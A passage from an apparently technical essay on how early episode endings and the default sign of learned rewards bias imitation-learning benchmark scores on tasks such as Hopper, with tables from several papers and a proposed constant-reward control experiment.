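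In the absorbing version, if the reference policy chooses uniformly among four actions, the penalty per step is proportional to ln 4 − H, where H is the entropy of the agent's policy. Soft actor-critic drops the constant ln 4 and rewards entropy. This is harmless when the agent cannot affect how long it collects the reward, but in the absorbing version the agent can. Dropping the constant, which Milosevic and colleagues call a living cost, turns a nonnegative penalty into a nonnegative bonus, and they give an example in which this changes the best policy.

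They tested the approach on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots must avoid hazards. Both versions had far fewer violations than the same kind of learner without constraints, and kept most of the reward. On two tasks, CarButton and PointGoal, neither version brought violations below the required limit. The method doesn't guarantee meeting the limit, because the designer has to choose how steeply α falls, and the right setting varies between environments.

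The virtual-termination version also learned to walk in three detailed simulations of human muscles and bones, where the goal was to use little effort while moving at 1.1 metres per second or faster. It used the same schedule for α in all three models and met the speed requirement with less effort than a method designed for that problem. Each result comes from three training runs.

### Arriving without stopping

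A step penalty can also produce unintended behavior, comparable to the robot that stands still. If the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, nothing that happens afterwards affects its return. The fastest way to arrive is often to accelerate as hard as possible and never brake, which control theorists call a bang-bang solution.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, study this in agents that learn to reach any goal they are given. An agent pays 1 for every step on which it has not yet arrived. If T is the arrival time, its value is

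Q = −Σ γ^t Pr(T > t)

summed over all steps t from 0. The method estimates these probabilities with tools from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for an event to occur. Despite the name, the agent's preference is for finishing quickly.

With this objective, a simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over on arrival. As its network grew from 4 to 32 layers, the share of episodes in which it touched the goal rose from under 40% to 100%, but the time it spent there stayed close to zero. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target hit the cube so hard that it slid past the target. Both agents were optimising the objective well, so more capacity could not have fixed the problem.

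Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the definition of arrival so that the per-step penalty stops only once the agent has been at the goal for k steps in a row. An agent that rushes through the target therefore keeps being penalized. With k = 32, the humanoid with a 32-layer network slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1000 steps at the goal. With k = 20, the arm reached the target reliably and left the cube there.

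A requirement of 32 steps produces hundreds of steps of standing because the policy receives only the current state and the goal, with no count of the steps it has completed. If it can balance at the goal for 32 steps, it will tend to choose the same actions on the 33rd.

The minimum k depends on the robot. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues used 16-layer networks to estimate the probability that an agent would be away from the goal after first meeting the requirement.

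| Consecutive steps required, k | Arm pushing a cube | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | below 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 0 | 0.43 |

A cube stays where the arm leaves it, so requiring a few steps at the goal is enough to rule out a hard shove. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and it can spend eight steps passing slowly through the goal while already falling. A four-legged robot in a maze didn't need this requirement. With k = 1, it overshot slightly, turned back and still spent more than 800 of 1000 steps at the goal, because arriving at full speed did not knock it over.

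The requirement gives the designer another setting to choose, although the study used only the values 1, 20 and 32 across its twelve tasks. It also doesn't help an agent that never arrives. On the hardest pushing task, the arm rarely touched the cube during random exploration, and the agent failed to learn regardless of how arrival was defined.

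## What do benchmark scores show when episodes can end early?

A designer who matches the sign of a reward to the rule for ending episodes gives the learner knowledge of the task. This is fine if the aim is to make a robot walk, but it is a problem in a benchmark for learning from demonstrations. The score should measure what a method learned from the demonstrations, and part of it may come from the ending rule instead.

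The imitation library's maintainers consider this serious enough that, by default, their software blocks several methods from training on tasks with a variable horizon. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe the library in *imitation* as a tested set of seven algorithms for learning from demonstrations or preferences.

### The case against early endings

The argument in the imitation library's documentation starts from the fact that people write the rules for ending episodes by hand for each task. Whoever set Hopper's limits of 0.7 metres and 0.2 radians had already decided that a toppled robot has failed. The rule therefore contains information about the reward, even if the learner never sees the reward.

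The maintainers argue that in CartPole and MountainCar a learner needs only one more bit of information, the sign of the reward. This is true because the reward is a constant in both tasks, +1 in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar. A learner with the right sign has recovered the reward up to a positive scale factor, and a random guess would get the sign right half the time. One bit is not enough in Hopper, where the reward also depends on forward speed. The maintainers cite an untrained discriminator that reached a third of the expert's Hopper score, which suggests a large leak from early termination but does not explain the other two thirds.

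The next premise is that rewards in many algorithms have a default sign. A biased method can beat an unbiased one when that sign suits the task, even if it has learned no more from the demonstrations, and loses when it doesn't, so rankings can reflect luck. According to the documentation, two implementations of the same algorithm may also score differently for this reason alone.

Orsini and colleagues provide the best evidence that reward bias can raise benchmark scores. The reward −ln(1−D) lost its advantage once they enabled the absorbing state, so they conclude that reward bias, more than imitation, had driven much of the learning. The tasks in their benchmark all reward long episodes and therefore favour the same methods, so adding more walking robots would not average out that advantage.

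### Does a learned absorbing reward stop the leak?

Learning a reward for the absorbing state corrects the bias toward longer or shorter episodes that comes from the reward's sign. The imitation library's maintainers object that the end of an episode still leaks information about the true reward, and that the correction only lets all algorithms exploit this information equally.

I think they are right that the leak remains. In Hopper, the extra number that marks the absorbing state is enough to identify the agent's failures. The discriminator doesn't have to learn what a fall looks like, because the task's designer has already defined it. This probably helps little here, since torso height is already among the 11 numbers in the observation. It could matter much more in a task with camera images, where success and failure may differ by a few pixels.

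With the absorbing state enabled, all methods receive the same information from the ending, but some use it better than others. The −ln(1−D) reward still lagged on Humanoid, and in Jena and colleagues' maze with four doors, the corrected method did about as well as an agent choosing doors at random.

### Fixed-horizon versions of the tasks

The maintainers recommend evaluating only on tasks with a fixed horizon. Their software raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on tasks with a variable horizon. Users can override the error, but the maintainers do not support that mode and say they won't tune their algorithms for it. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states the learner has visited, because both methods learn from single steps and get no information from an episode's ending.

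The documentation lists three situations in which an override may make sense: studying the bias itself, only checking that code runs, and working on a task with a trivial ending and a complex goal. An example of the third is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. The maintainers ask researchers to disclose the ending prominently in that case.

A companion project, seals, supplies replacement tasks: small diagnostic problems and "renovated" versions of popular benchmarks, including the simulated robots. The renovated versions remove side channels such as episode boundaries and scores visible in the observation. They also add to the observation whatever is needed to compute the true reward, so that a learner can in principle recover it.

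One tool described in seals' *Utilities* converts an existing task so that episodes continue past their original end, with the same final observation and a true reward of zero at every later step. If a MountainCar demonstrator reaches the flag after 110 of 200 steps, the recording has 90 steps (45%) at the flag, and a learner can infer from the demonstration that the flag matters. A constant learned reward gives the same return whatever the car does, so its sign no longer affects performance.

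After this conversion, the hand-written rule still decides when the environment freezes, so an agent that falls in a converted Hopper can never get up. Switching off early endings inside the simulator removes the rule. The fallen robot then lies on the floor with its motors still working, and nothing marks the moment of failure.

A well-known precedent for fixed horizons is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of behaviour and removed variable-length episodes. They explain that, with these removed, the agent must learn the task such that "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do", a passage quoted in the imitation library's documentation. If episodes could still have ended early, an agent could have learned to stay upright without anyone having preferred that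 behaviour.

### Two tests with three states

*DERAIL* includes two small tasks that reveal whether an algorithm's rewards are positive or negative by default. In both, every action in the first state leads to the second, where the agent can go back or move to a terminal state. Episodes last at most ten steps. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the best policy avoids the terminal state for all ten steps, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where the best policy reaches it in two.

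The suite covers behavioural cloning, three implementations of GAIL, several versions of AIRL, a method that learns from preferences, and two older inverse reinforcement learning methods that ran only on fixed-horizon tasks. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with 15 seeds, mostly on default settings. The clearest results on the two tasks were these:

| Learner | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
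| GAIL, from the imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Expert level |
| Learning from preferences | Random to expert, depending on the seed | Random to expert, depending on the seed |

All three GAIL programs implement the same published algorithm, and each had as many demonstration steps as training steps. The half a million demonstration steps showed the right choice in the only state that offers a choice, but the default reward sign still overrode them. This strongly supports the claim that bias alone can make implementations differ, although largely the same researchers produced this result and the library's warning.

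The preference learner failed differently because it compares segments of equal length. Every step gives the same reward, so all segments tie. The comparisons carry no information, and the reward network keeps its random starting values. The sign of those values determines whether the agent stays or leaves.

*DERAIL*'s scores on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− are useful only if read separately. The suite sets a random policy to 0 and the expert to 1. If episodes begin in the first state, a random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average. A learner that always leaves then scores (2 − 3.875)/(10 − 3.875) = −0.31 on EarlyTerm+, while one that always stays scores (−10 + 3.875)/(−2 + 3.875) = −3.27 on EarlyTerm−, which the suite reports as −1. Averaged over the two tasks, the learner that always leaves scores 0.35 and the one that always stays scores 0, although neither has learned anything.

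### Reasons to keep early endings

Ending episodes early has the advantage that the agent doesn't practise in situations it can't recover from, as noted in the documentation of the imitation library. In Hopper this effect is large early in training. A random policy probably falls within about 20 steps, so with a fixed horizon of 1000 steps the robot would spend about 98% of its first episodes on the floor.

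*MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, gives the same reason for stopping an episode once the animal strays too far from the recording in position, orientation or joint angles. This rule also leaks information, but most of it comes from the demonstration, so the objection to hand-written endings applies only to the thresholds. A constant +1 per step would be a crude imitation reward here, since the animal can keep collecting it only by following the recording.

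In many real tasks, engineers also know what can end an episode and have no reason to hide it from the learner. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a physical robot trained with imitation rewards. Training episodes stop if its head or torso touches the ground or if the two collide, and a survival reward keeps the robot from seeking an early end. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn from demonstrations alone that falling is bad. A benchmark with the same endings is a realistic test of the whole system, but a poor test of how much the demonstrations contributed.

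A fixed horizon can also change the task. When episodes no longer end at touchdown, a lunar lander has to learn to rest on the ground, and Wang and colleagues saw landers trained with GAIL hover instead. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) uses a fixed horizon of 250 steps for Lunar Lander, along with a custom reward.

A compromise is to stop the simulation after a failure but record the stop as a truncation, as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* does for emergency stops. This avoids wasting data, and a constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer ending the episode or continuing it. But the agent has no data on what follows a fall, so its estimate of the fallen state's value is a guess.

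How much a trivial termination condition reveals about a task depends on the skill required. Knowing that a robot should stay upright hardly helps it solve a Rubik's cube, but it helps a good deal in Hopper, where standing still for a whole episode earns more than a quarter of the expert's score.

### What recent papers do

Papers differ in whether they fix episode lengths on the simulated walkers. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) follow the library's advice and fix episodes at 1000 steps on Hopper, Walker2d and three other robot tasks. They disclose that they let episode lengths vary on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixed lengths made performance there much worse. They do not report a constant-reward control.

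The exception matters because they used one of those games, Space Invaders, to search for a new reward formula. A language model combined existing formulas into 200 candidates, and the search kept those whose agents behaved most like the demonstrator. In terms of the discriminator's output D and its logit h, the winner was

r = ½ D (1 + tanh h)

The new formula's reward is about 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. It is never negative, so it has a survival bias, and the search that found it ran on a game where surviving probably helps. On the MinAtar games, the new formula beat all the existing ones, while AIRL's h and ln D did badly. Chirra and colleagues suggest that these two produce mostly negative rewards, which encourage agents to end the game.

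The fixed-length robot tasks are a partial check on this, because the sign of the new formula's reward cannot help when every episode has the same length. The formula still had the best mean score on these tasks, though its median was slightly lower than AIRL's. AIRL also did slightly better than GAIL on them, after doing worse on MinAtar. This reversal is what one would expect if early endings had affected the ranking, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

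In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) compare their method, PIRO, with 12 others, using one demonstration per walking task and five runs each. They do not say how they treat episodes that end early, and they do not report a constant-reward control. The table shows average scores for some of these methods.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
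|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3633 | 5525 | 5926 | 12,266 |
| PIRO | 3362 | 5644 | 5967 | 12,587 |
| GAIL | 3536 | 4158 | 997 | 1299 |
| AIRL | 14 | 73 | 991 | 2251 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 3322 | −3 | 924 | 9645 |

GAIL scores far higher than AIRL on Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall normally ends the episode, and lower on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early. AIRL scores 14 on Hopper, which is below a random policy's score. This pattern looks like an effect of the reward's default sign, but other causes must also contribute. Discriminator-Actor-Critic scores −3 on Walker2d although it corrects the bias, and AIRL's score on Ant is too high for an agent that falls at once.

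Ant gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays healthy, so a robot that stands still for 1000 steps collects about 1000. GAIL, AIRL, Discriminator-Actor-Critic and two other methods in the comparison all score slightly less than that, so they may have learned little more than how to stand. PIRO's results are harder to attribute to a leak, because it also matches the demonstrator on HalfCheetah.

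*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) again uses Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah. Its baselines include GAIL, AIRL, PWIL, LS-IQ and a variant of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which differ in the default sign of their rewards or in how they treat the absorbing state. It has no constant-reward baseline.

A score above the demonstrator's does not by itself show that early termination leaked information about the reward. In *SD2AIL* (2025), agents trained on one demonstration reached at most 3441 on Hopper, where episodes can end early, and 5885 on HalfCheetah, where they never do. These scores were 1% and 26% above the demonstrator's, respectively.

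Researchers can also leak the ending rule through text. *PROF* has a language model write reward code for Hopper, and the prompt includes the 0.7-metre limit and the fact that forward movement earns most of the reward. A fixed horizon would not remove this information from the prompt.

Many papers that use robomimic state openly how episodes end, because success is the task reward. *QF3* (2026) starts from a cloned policy and gives −1 per step until the arm succeeds or runs out of time. *OGPO* (2026) also gives −1 per step, but 0 for the step that succeeds. Neither method is presented as learning the goal from demonstrations, so episode endings have no goal information to leak. Their reward is already the constant reward that a control experiment would use.

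*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses different rewards for different fine-tuning methods. One method gets −1 per step and 0 on success, while the others get 0 per step and 1 on success. One reward may be easier to learn from than the other, so comparing the fine-tuning methods would be unreliable. This doesn't affect the paper's main comparison, which is between ways of pretraining the policy under the same fine-tuning method.

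Benchmark scores need more cautious interpretation when a method learns its reward. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* discloses that its agents with the learned reward get the same success signal from the simulator as the competitors that receive −1 per step. Its XQC baseline is close to a constant-reward control, and the earlier CSIL paper includes a proper one.

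### How to run and read a constant-reward control

The control replaces the learned reward with a constant and keeps everything else the same, including the starting policy, the stored data and the tuning effort. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two informative rewards. It trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid on 12 recorded motions, with five seeds each, and changed only whether the reward came from a motion-tracking formula or a discriminator. Joint-position errors were about 1.8 times lower with the tracking formula. A constant could be added as a third reward in the same design.

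Both a positive and a negative constant are worth running, since the wrong sign gives a misleadingly low baseline. Freezing the discriminator at D = 0.5 is not enough for AIRL, because this makes h zero, whereas h is negative on average at the start of real training. The size of the constant should be close to the average learned reward if the algorithm also adds an entropy bonus or penalises departures from a cloned policy. Testing two constants with five runs each on the five walking tasks that Chen and colleagues used would add 50 runs to more than 300.

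The control becomes much more informative if the researcher repeats it with early endings switched off and also trains agents on the true reward. Suppose Hopper gave these scores:

| Reward | Early endings on | Early endings off |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3000 | 2800 |
| Learned reward | 2700 | 900 |
| Constant, +1 per step | 1000 | 100 |

When episodes can end early, agents trained on the learned reward score 2700 points, 90% of the score from the true reward, but a constant reward yields 1000 points without any demonstrations. When episodes cannot end early, the learned reward scores only 800 points more than the constant reward. Agents trained on the true reward lose little, so slower training cannot explain the drop, and the method must have relied on early endings. If all three scores had fallen together, harder training would be the more likely cause.

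The right-hand column is necessary even when the constant reward fails, because a reward's sign could still help a learned reward when it achieves nothing alone, for instance by keeping the robot upright long enough to discover a hop. If the constant reward does well with early endings off, the score must come from something other than early endings, such as the cloned policy.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a different question, whether early endings on Hopper make hindsight relabeling more harmful. This technique reuses old experience as if the agent had had other preferences. The standardised effect was −2.86 with early endings and −0.51 without. The technique did as much damage on HalfCheetah and on a swimming robot, which never end early, so early endings amplify the harm but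 are not required for it. With another version of the technique, the estimated difference was small and its confidence interval included zero, so the result of a control run on one implementation may not carry over to another.

Return alone can also be a poor guide to what the agents learned, so a control experiment should include episode length and distance travelled. *LocoMuJoCo* measures the error against the recorded motion, so a robot that stood still through a recording of a walk would score badly however long it survived.
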